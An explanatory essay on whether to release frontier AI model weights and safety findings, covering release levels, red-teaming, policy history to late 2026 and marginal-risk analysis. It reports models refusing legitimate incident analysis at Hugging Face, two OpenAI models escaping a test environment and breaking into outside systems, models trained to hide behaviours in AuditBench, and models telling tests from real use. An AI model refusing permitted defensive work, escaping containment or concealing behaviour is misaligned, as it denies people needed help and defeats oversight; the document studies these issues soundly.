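# Open or Restricted Release of Frontier AI Models and Their Safety Findings

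## What a release makes available, and what cannot be taken back

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its developer can post it for anyone to download, keep it on its own servers and sell access, or reserve it for chosen users. The developer must also decide whether to publish what it learned from testing the model, such as whether it helps people break into computer networks or how easily users can get around its refusals. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about both decisions. Some ask, as a security engineer would about any change to a system, how much danger a release adds to what attackers already have. Others, drawing on nuclear non-proliferation, want a capability limit above which nobody publishes a model. Much of the dispute arises because a published model is a set of files, and its developer cannot get the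 copies back.

### Weights, and what it takes to use them

The most important files in a release contain the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Producing the weights is expensive, but copying them takes only storage and bandwidth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

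Running a model costs more than copying it. GPT-2, the OpenAI model whose release in 2019 started the modern argument, has 1.5 billion weights in its largest version and fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. At one byte per weight that is 2.8 terabytes, nearly all of which should be in fast memory for the model to answer at a useful speed, so the user needs to own or rent a cluster of data-centre processors. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by the analyst firm RedMonk, rates K3 as impractical to run locally. Smaller models perform less badly than one might expect. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index of AI tests, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored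 twenty-three points below. The cost of hardware therefore keeps the largest models from hobbyists, but hardly from a company, a government or anyone who can rent machines by the hour.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a small set of new examples. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training. In 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to turn the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models into a passable chatbot, Alpaca. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

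Calling open-weight models "open source", as people often do, overstates what is released. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, so a competent programmer can see how the program works and rebuild it. An open-weight release is more like a compiled program. Others can run and alter the model, but the release leaves out the training data and usually the training code, so they cannot retrain it from scratch or check what went into it. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026. None had the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source. Some models do come with weights, data and code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, which Lambert helped build at the nonprofit Ai2. Both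 exist mainly for research.

Licences also differ. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses the permissive MIT licence, whereas a business that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue exceeds $20 million. Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these terms. They are also weak protection against misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence expressly forbade it.

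### The range of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and later writers have divided it slightly differently. The argument about safety depends on how control passes from the developer to everybody else as a release becomes more open.

| Form of release | Example | What the developer can still do | What outsiders can do |
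|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Google's Flamingo | Anything, including deleting the model | Read whatever the developer publishes about it |
| Trusted access | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Vet users, log requests, patch, ban, end the programme | Vetted users can send requests; nobody else can |
| Public hosted access | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | Filter and log requests, patch for all users at once, ban accounts, withdraw the model | Send requests and study the answers; on some services, fine-tune on the developer's machines |
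| Open weights | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Publish a better version, ask websites to remove copies, sue over the licence | Inspect, run privately, fine-tune, remove safeguards, pass copies on |
| Full publication | OLMo, Pythia | The same as with open weights | All of that, and also examine the training data and reproduce the training |

The largest step is from hosted access to open weights. When every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can see what people ask for and act on it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, with naming this arrangement "structured access", in which the developer sets the rules of use, monitors compliance, and can revoke access. If someone discovers a phrasing that gets past the model's refusals, a company that hosts the model can block it for all its customers the same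 day. Once the weights are published, the company can release a corrected version, but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot make anyone install it, and a user who wants the flaw will keep the old files.

Özcan and colleagues write that there is "no undo button" for a release, though taking the files down helps a little. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a copy, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual bad actors. A determined bad actor will still find the model on another site or on somebody's disk.

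Many users are attracted to open-weight models because the developer no longer controls them. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can change or retire the hospital's copy. Amazon (2026) said it published the weights of its new model Ergo because customers wanted to be in control of their AI.

Withholding the weights is not perfectly safe either. Someone may steal or leak them, and a competitor can copy some of the model's ability without them through distillation, which means training another model on a hosted model's answers to a large number of questions. Restriction is still valuable because it leaves the developer able to respond to problems. Gated downloads are an intermediate option in which approved applicants receive the files, but the restriction fails once a recipient shares them.

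### What testers find

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or do harm. The testers may be the developer's staff, outside contractors or a government institute. They write requests meant to get around the model's refusals, give it tools and a simulated company network to break into, or have biologists judge whether its advice would help a novice. If the model's weights will be public, a sensible test also includes modifying it as an attacker could. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned copies of them for harmful purposes and reported that even these stayed below its threshold for high capability.

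Such work can reveal a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would give novices meaningful help towards biological weapons. It can also reveal a weakness in a safeguard. Developers now measure how often a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document. For models released up to August 2025, an attacker given ten attempts still succeeded fairly often, although the rate had been falling. A model set to examine other people's software can also find flaws there. According to RedMonk, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos publicly for fear that would-be attackers would use it to find and exploit vulnerabilities with trivial ease.

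Different people need to act on each of these findings, which affects who should see them. The developer can repair a weak safeguard if it still hosts the model. Only a program's maintainers can repair a flaw in it, and until they do, the finding endangers everyone who runs the program, including people who don't use the AI model. A dangerous capability can't be patched in the same way, but one can put safeguards around it, train it out of the model or decline to release the model.

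Failing to find a dangerous ability also proves less than finding one, because testers may have missed it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

Publishing a model and publishing what testers found are separate choices, so whether a model is open or closed is a poor guide to how much the public knows about its risks. Developers have made these choices in every combination. With gpt-oss, OpenAI published both the weights and the results of its adversarial fine-tuning. Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025 but, as Özcan and colleagues observed that July, no assessment against its own safety framework. OpenAI had done the reverse in February 2019, when it withheld the full GPT-2 but published a paper about it and an account of the misuse it feared. In July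 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 as a hosted model with no safety report, and in August it published a model card, a short document on a model's testing and limits.

### How the question arose

For years, researchers normally shared their trained models, and OpenAI itself published the weights of GPT-1 in June 2018. But eight months later, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model that wrote coherent paragraphs and said that the company would release only a much smaller version, citing "malicious applications of the technology". These included fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) reports that academics in the field were mostly irritated, and that some suspected a bid for publicity.

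OpenAI then carried out the first staged release of a large language model, publishing versions with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It could have stopped between any two steps, and in August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the latest version might make it do so, but neither did. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the exercise, records "minimal evidence of misuse so far". Sceptics could take that as proof that the caution had been needless, and OpenAI could answer that nobody knew in February how little misuse there would be. By the last stage other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field one complete test case.

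In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA as a gated download, offering the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept spreading. That July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, openly.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to study models with widely available weights. NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agency advised the US government to build the capacity to monitor the risks and not to restrict open weights for now. President Trump revoked the executive order in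 January 2025.

In the same month DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. On a number of tests it performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, and anyone could download it. By the end of the month Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. Until R1, people could discuss open weights largely as a question of what a few American companies should do. Now an American company could no longer assume that keeping its own model closed would keep a comparable one from the public.

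### Who releases what in December 2026

The most capable publicly available models are American and closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index on 3 December. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that closed models had reached about three months earlier. Laboratories may have reached it even sooner with models they have not released.

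Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, though the field has widened since the summer. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 at the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and it became the leading American open-weight model, about six months behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure. Meta had meanwhile moved from open Llama models to a closed model, Muse Spark, and then released an open-weight version of it.

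*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter model on 16 November and kept its weights closed. The weights of its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, are public. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, reports that Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model whose weights Alibaba released, and that the company now plans to release the weights of only smaller Qwen4 models.

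## The case for open release

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, anyone could download a model that rivalled the best American ones. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Much of the American technology industry objected in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which summarizes most of the case for open release.

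### The July letter

The letter appeared on 24 July, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote his first post on X about it. *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reported 32 signatories that day, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined after the first announcement. By 3 August Microsoft listed more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories, though Anthropic did not sign.

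The signatories argue that open weights let a startup or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for routine work. They say open weights also make model developers compete, along with the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. Customers can keep control of their data, adapt the model to their needs, and avoid being tied to one supplier. The signatories also say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many teams can examine an open model and fix the flaws they find. They add that closed models can also be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that wide access seemed at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

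The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases the weights, it loses control of them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still oppose prohibition and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They don't explain how to respond to a harm demonstrated after release.

They ask policymakers for computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal way to improve a model, but accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the only surprising part of the letter.

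Many of the signatories stand to make money from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Forlini suggests that users of these models could become Nvidia's main customers as OpenAI and Anthropic turn to their own chips. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run the models. Replit sells a programming platform built on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because the company mainly sells access to closed models. Forlini guesses that OpenAI fears a government that decides which models a company may offer. In June the administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since cheap open models compete with its closed ones. These interests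 make the number of signatures weak evidence for the letter's arguments, though people with no product to sell make many of the same arguments.

### Outside scrutiny and the comparison with software

The signatories argue that a system open to examination should end up safer than a secret one, because outsiders will find some of the flaws that the developer's own testers miss, and people can repair a flaw once they know about it. They cite open-source software, which now runs much of the internet, as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

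Cryptographers reached a similar view long before there was open-source software. Auguste Kerckhoffs, who studied military ciphers in the nineteenth century, held that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the cipher works. Under this principle, according to the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, all the security should rest in a secret key. Schneier (2004) explains in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that a key is short and easy to change, whereas an algorithm makes a terrible secret, and that security that depends on secrecy can't be recovered once the secret is lost. He adds that software companies used to deny their bugs and leave them unfixed until researchers began routinely publishing them. Schneier's objection to relying on secrecy also applies to an AI company whose safety plan depends on nobody stealing its model weights.

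But access to a model's weights doesn't yet allow the scrutiny that source code does. A programmer can often find the faulty line in a program, while nobody can reliably do the same with billions of weights. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced tools for looking inside models, describes their decision-making as "largely opaque". *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) objects that people who have only the weights are still mostly watching outputs and can check far less than a software auditor can. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out that even when a developer discloses its training procedure, outsiders can't confirm that it produced the weights.

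In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. They trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. When the agent could use only ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the internals. It had a second model write many varied fragments of text for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or altered the internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but often lowered it on harder ones. This was partly because the agent made poor use of the evidence the tools gave it, so a better investigator might get more from them. Still, access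 to weights has so far helped auditors much less than access to source code.

Fixing a released model also differs from patching software. People install a security update because the bug endangers them, and a hospital will replace a model that invents symptoms, but an attacker has no reason to replace a model that helps him. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't apply to model weights either, because it relies on a secret key. An eavesdropper who knows how a cipher works still needs the key to read a message, while anyone who downloads a model's weights can use the model without one.

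Defenders of open release answer part of this by arguing that outsiders can find a model's failures without understanding its internals, and that more testers will find more failures. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) expects civil society, regulators and downstream developers to help test models. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, observes that a business can probe a model for backdoors or deceptive answers before putting it into a product. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, adds that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model, so whoever deploys a model can put filters and checks around it. These arguments make a good case that openness helps people who want a safe model, but they don't address people who want an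 unsafe one.

### Single points of failure and concentrated power

If a few companies hold all the most capable models, everyone else depends on those companies' security and judgement. When one of them fails, all its customers are affected at once. On this argument, open release reduces the damage that any single failure or owner can do.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, develops the technical half of the argument well. They compare reliance on a few models to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many machines had the same weaknesses. If thousands of applications use the same model, an attacker who learns how to manipulate it can manipulate all of them.

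Two events in the summer of 2026 showed the risks of depending on closed models. When the government forced Fable 5 off the market, its users lost access, whereas a company with its own copy of an open model would have kept it. Then in July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the intrusion, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then made progress with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A developer could avoid such refusals by vetting defenders and giving them a less restricted model, but only if it did so before the emergency.

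The political half of the case is about who should hold power. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published in August 2026, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg thinks that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about hacking, business and AI itself, where many systems with different owners would keep one another in check. He most fears that leading laboratories will train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Brookings makes a more ordinary point, that a handful of dominant companies could capture their regulators and get rules written that keep competitors out.

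The lawyer example works because one lawyer can answer another. It is less reassuring where attack is easier than defence. If every home had a superintelligent biologist, the others might not be able to stop one who wanted to start an epidemic. Zuckerberg treats biology separately for a similar reason. He wants governments to control dangerous materials, and he would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

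Companies can also provide wide access without publishing weights. Much of what Zuckerberg proposes is a personal agent for billions of people, which Meta could host while keeping much of the power. Publishing weights gives users control of a particular model, but the developer keeps the power to make the next one. Meta and Alibaba have both withheld the weights of leading models after publishing earlier ones, and users could not stop them. Open models, like closed ones, can also create monocultures. AI Frontiers counted 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama by August 2025. Many derivatives may have inherited any weakness in the original model, and no single company can patch them all.

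### Research that needs the weights

Some safety research requires reading or changing the numbers inside a model, which hosted services normally don't allow. If nobody publishes weights, only a developer's staff and the people it gives access to can do this research. Narayanan and Kapoor list this as one of the drawbacks of restriction.

There is plenty of evidence that safety research benefits from open weights. Google DeepMind built its Gemma Scope 2 tools around the open-weight Gemma 3 models so that outside researchers could use them. Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 models by further training Meta's Llama 3.3, added smaller versions built on Alibaba's Qwen 3, and published them all for others to practise on. Most of these researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so even Anthropic, which did not sign the July letter, benefits from other companies' open releases.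 Research on making safeguards harder to remove also needs weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests of open models under malicious fine-tuning. It lists ease of study among the benefits of open models, though it describes external filters as trivial to disable.

However, this research used models some way behind the frontier. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3 was more than a year old when *AuditBench* appeared. The argument therefore supports regularly releasing fairly capable open models more strongly than it supports releasing the most capable ones. A defender of releasing the most capable models could answer that new dangers will appear first in those models, and that outsiders need the weights to check the developer's claims. Giving outside researchers confidential access would meet some of this need, but the developer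 would then choose its own examiners.

### Users who would go elsewhere

The fourth argument is that a restriction in one country would leave the world with about as many dangerous open models as before. Businesses and researchers want models that are cheap and that they can modify and run privately. Most of the best open models are already Chinese, and an American rule on release binds only American developers. On this view, if the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights, users would download Chinese models instead.

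The July letter only hints at this, in a phrase about restrictions that "drive innovation overseas". It mentions neither China nor Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) noticed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Hedlin (2026) makes the argument more fully in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, granting the risks of open weights but concluding that the United States should make safer open models. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models met set standards of performance and safety. American researchers would work out how to remove dangerous abilities and build safeguards that are hard to strip, and other countries could adopt the methods. If such safeguards prove impossible, the plan loses much of its benefit.

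Brookings also objects to a separate policy, banning the use of Chinese models, because it expects a ban to invite retaliation and to have effects similar to those of American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. The tariffs have kept those cars out of the United States, and in its view American buyers pay more for a smaller choice while Chinese manufacturers rapidly take over markets elsewhere.

This is an argument against acting alone, and it would be much weaker if China agreed to the same limits. Hedlin thinks American open models would make an agreement more likely, because both governments would be restricting something they had. The argument also depends on the gap between the two countries' models. As long as the best American models are several months ahead, publishing one would release capabilities that no Chinese open model yet offers, and the added danger has to be estimated for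 each model.

### Permitted by default

Based on these arguments, AI Frontiers proposes that governments permit powerful open models unless they pose "an unacceptable risk that cannot be mitigated through less costly means". Whoever wants a restriction bears the burden of proof. They must have evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence, weigh the risk against the benefits people would lose, and look for other ways to reduce the risk before restricting the model. Often someone other than the model's developer can reduce it. A bank can block a payment, a software company can patch its program, and a laboratory supplier can refuse to sell the ingredients of a weapon.

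The commentary accepts controls on tools designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible use. It would also let governments, if necessary, require frontier developers to have outsiders test a model before release, share the findings with government institutes, and write down the reasons for the release. It acknowledges that closed developers' safeguards measurably lower some risks and that an open model may be impossible to withdraw.

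The commentary compares AI with groceries, electricity and the web, which people would not accept restrictions on without compelling evidence of harm. A regulator can usually wait for evidence about a food and then have it recalled, but evidence about published weights may arrive too late to be of use. The tests before release therefore have to be good enough to find the danger, and they sometimes miss it.

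The facts have also changed since August 2025, when the commentary could say that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Someone could keep the rule and still conclude from this newer evidence that a particular model should stay closed.

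### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such evidence will ever be precise enough. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past ones, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They would therefore spend less effort on predicting which model is too dangerous and more on resilience, which is society's ability to deal with harm. The measures they propose include early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and help for software developers to adopt AI for their own defence.

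A resilient society should be able to absorb the release of a dangerous open model, the theft of a closed one or a sudden fall in the cost of training. A policy that depends on keeping models in a few hands fails in all three cases. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 sequel from the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers some precedents. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them, defenders adopted them, and software became safer.

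These precedents are encouraging but limited. Encryption mainly protects, and a tool that finds flaws automatically doesn't plan and carry out an intrusion as an AI agent can. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that, for a period in the early internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

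Resilience by itself also doesn't require open release, since hospitals would benefit from better defenses whether or not developers publish their weights. Narayanan and Kapoor put open releases in a separate group of measures, which would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course, but a change would come too late for models already published.

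The defences also have to be in place when the models arrive. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States government is not known for being good at this. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides support.

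## Risk management in the manner of cybersecurity: measuring the added risk of a release

Defenders of open release mostly agree that a model could be too dangerous to publish, but they want evidence before anyone restricts one. This requires estimating how much harm a particular release would add. The most developed method comes from computer security, where people have long decided which dangers to spend money reducing and which to accept.

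### Threats, defences and the risk that remains

Companies cannot protect everything against everyone, so their security staff start with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they would attack and how. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes several. In one, a criminal gang breaks into a small business through a flaw in an internet-facing application, copies its files, locks the originals, and demands money both to unlock them and to keep the copies private. In another, an amateur tricks employees by email. Training employees would help against the amateur but do little against the gang, so "cybercrime" is too broad a category to assess.

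The staff then estimate how likely each attack is and how much damage it would do. *CENTRY* (2026) adopts the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of risk, which combines the two. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) notes that assessors usually score likelihood using the available evidence and their own experience, without a statistical model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more demanding process, which starts with how often similar events have happened, adds incident reports and case studies, and has at least one specialist review each scenario.

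The company then considers its defences. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before any defences, from residual risk, which remains after them. The company can accept the residual risk, pay for more protection or give up the activity. It repeats the assessment when its systems or attackers change. Reassessment works poorly for published weights, because a developer can later change the defences around a model, or its decision about releasing the next one, but cannot undo the release.

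### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted threat modelling to open-weight releases. Their central idea is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They ask anyone who thinks open models will increase some kind of misuse to go through six steps. An example such as personalised scam emails makes the steps easier to follow.

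1. Identify the threat. The analyst says who would send the emails, with what resources, and how the scam would work. A lone fraudster and a state intelligence service need separate analyses.
2. Describe the existing risk. Scammers wrote convincing emails before there were open models, and the analyst needs to know how much harm they did.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, warnings built into operating systems, and laws against fraud.
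4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If the filters catch a scam equally well whoever wrote it, a model that writes better scams may add little.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. Defenders may improve the filters, perhaps with the same model.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for example about how fast models will improve or how quickly criminals will adopt them.

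In the fourth step, the analyst can also compare open release with offering the same model as a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version would be safe, since users can get around its safeguards too.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. The first was using a model to find flaws in software. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had free tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it breaks. The researchers also knew of no malicious user who had done this with an open model, and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems, which they know better than an attacker does.

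The second was making sexual images of real people without their consent. People had long done this with Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and one automated service on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images. But with an open image model, someone with no special skill can use a version fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and can run it on a laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk considerable. They thought there was no hope of stopping the spread of the general models, and recommended action against the fine-tuned versions and against websites that distribute the images.

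The developer can't recall the model in either case, so a rule based only on that fact would have treated the two cases alike. Under this method, the cases differ in what attackers had before the release and who can still stop the attackers.

The conclusion that Kapoor and colleagues reached about software flaws has become less reliable. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes the second assumption much harder to accept. The OpenAI models responsible were closed, so the incident doesn't show how much risk open models add. But because the paper states its assumptions, it is clear which part of the analysis needs redoing.

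### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, on whether they completed each step. Only a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, completed all six. They found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined, showed that most of these images came from the open Stable Diffusion models, and explained why watermarks and other defences fell short.

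By this scoring, four of the seven studies, on phishing, malware, disinformation and biological weapons, provided no evidence of marginal risk. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. It did not examine the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think probably exceeds the cost of writing. Gopal and colleagues, also in 2023, considered whether an untrained person could obtain a pandemic virus with a model's help, but did not compare the model with an internet search.

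The sample is small, and the scores are the judgements of a group that included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which all have an interest in open models. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study's conclusions may still be right, but a missing comparison cannot show that the danger is small. Someone who would publish until there is proof of harm and someone who would wait for proof of safety could both cite these seven scores in support of their position.

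Researchers have since supplied some of the missing comparisons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only a search engine. Two trials that Kapoor and colleagues cited in 2024 had found no significant advantage. The newer result is strong evidence that AI now helps with the knowledge part of the task, though an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. The participants used closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the trial doesn't measure how much publishing weights would add to what hosted AI already provides.

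### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals attempt a certain kind of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is the product of these three numbers, $20 million a year. If a developer then publishes a model that raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $30 million a year. The marginal risk of the release is the difference, $10 million a year.

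| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Harm per year | Change from before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1,000 | 2% | $20 million | – |
| After the release | 1,000 | 3% | $30 million | +$10 million |
| After the release, with twice as many attempts | 2,000 | 3% | $60 million | +$40 million |
| After the release, with a new defence that halves the success rate | 1,000 | 1.5% | $15 million | –$5 million |
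| The same defence without the release | 1,000 | 1% | $10 million | –$10 million |

Tests of a model usually try to measure the change in the success rate. If the model also lowers the cost of an attempt enough for criminals to make twice as many, the added harm is four times as large, and a test of skill alone would miss most of it.

The new defence brings the harm below its original level, but the developer can fairly say that the release did no damage only if the defence would not have existed without the release. If banks were going to install it anyway, the right comparison is between the last two rows, and the release still costs victims $5 million a year. If the banks need six months to install the defence, the first year's harm is $22.5 million, which is more than before the release.

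The example also shows why percentages can mislead. A rise from 2% to 3% is a 50% increase, but with only ten attempts a year it would add $100,000 of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Even a correct figure of $10 million would not be enough to decide whether to publish, because the model might save hospitals ten times as much, or almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot weigh harm against benefit or account for what is lost by withholding a model.

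### Describing the attacker

The success rate depends on who makes the attempt, and developers are often vague about this. Zhang read the safety policies that twelve frontier developers had published by April 2026. Magic, a small American company, described the attacker as a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax were largely missing from the group, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

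Security teams have catalogues of how attackers behave. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an intrusion into seven stages, beginning with reconnaissance, and defenders try to interrupt it at any stage. ATT&CK, maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, collects tactics from real incidents. These catalogues describe past attacks, but a developer has to consider what people might do once they have the model.

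Zhang, who wrote the paper as a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that before testing, developers describe each imagined attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels with fairly concrete boundaries. Money, for instance, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. A small group of extremists might have little money or equipment but a good deal of knowledge and patience, which a single label such as "low-resourced" would hide.

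The result of a test depends on which attacker the tester assumes. Without an agreed attacker, Zhang writes, each developer is "measuring a delta against a different zero". Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a step of an attack on each try, and the tries are independent. A tester who allows five tries, to represent an attacker in a hurry, will see at least one success about 10% of the time. A tester who allows a hundred, to represent a patient attacker with money for computing, will see at least one about 87% of the time.

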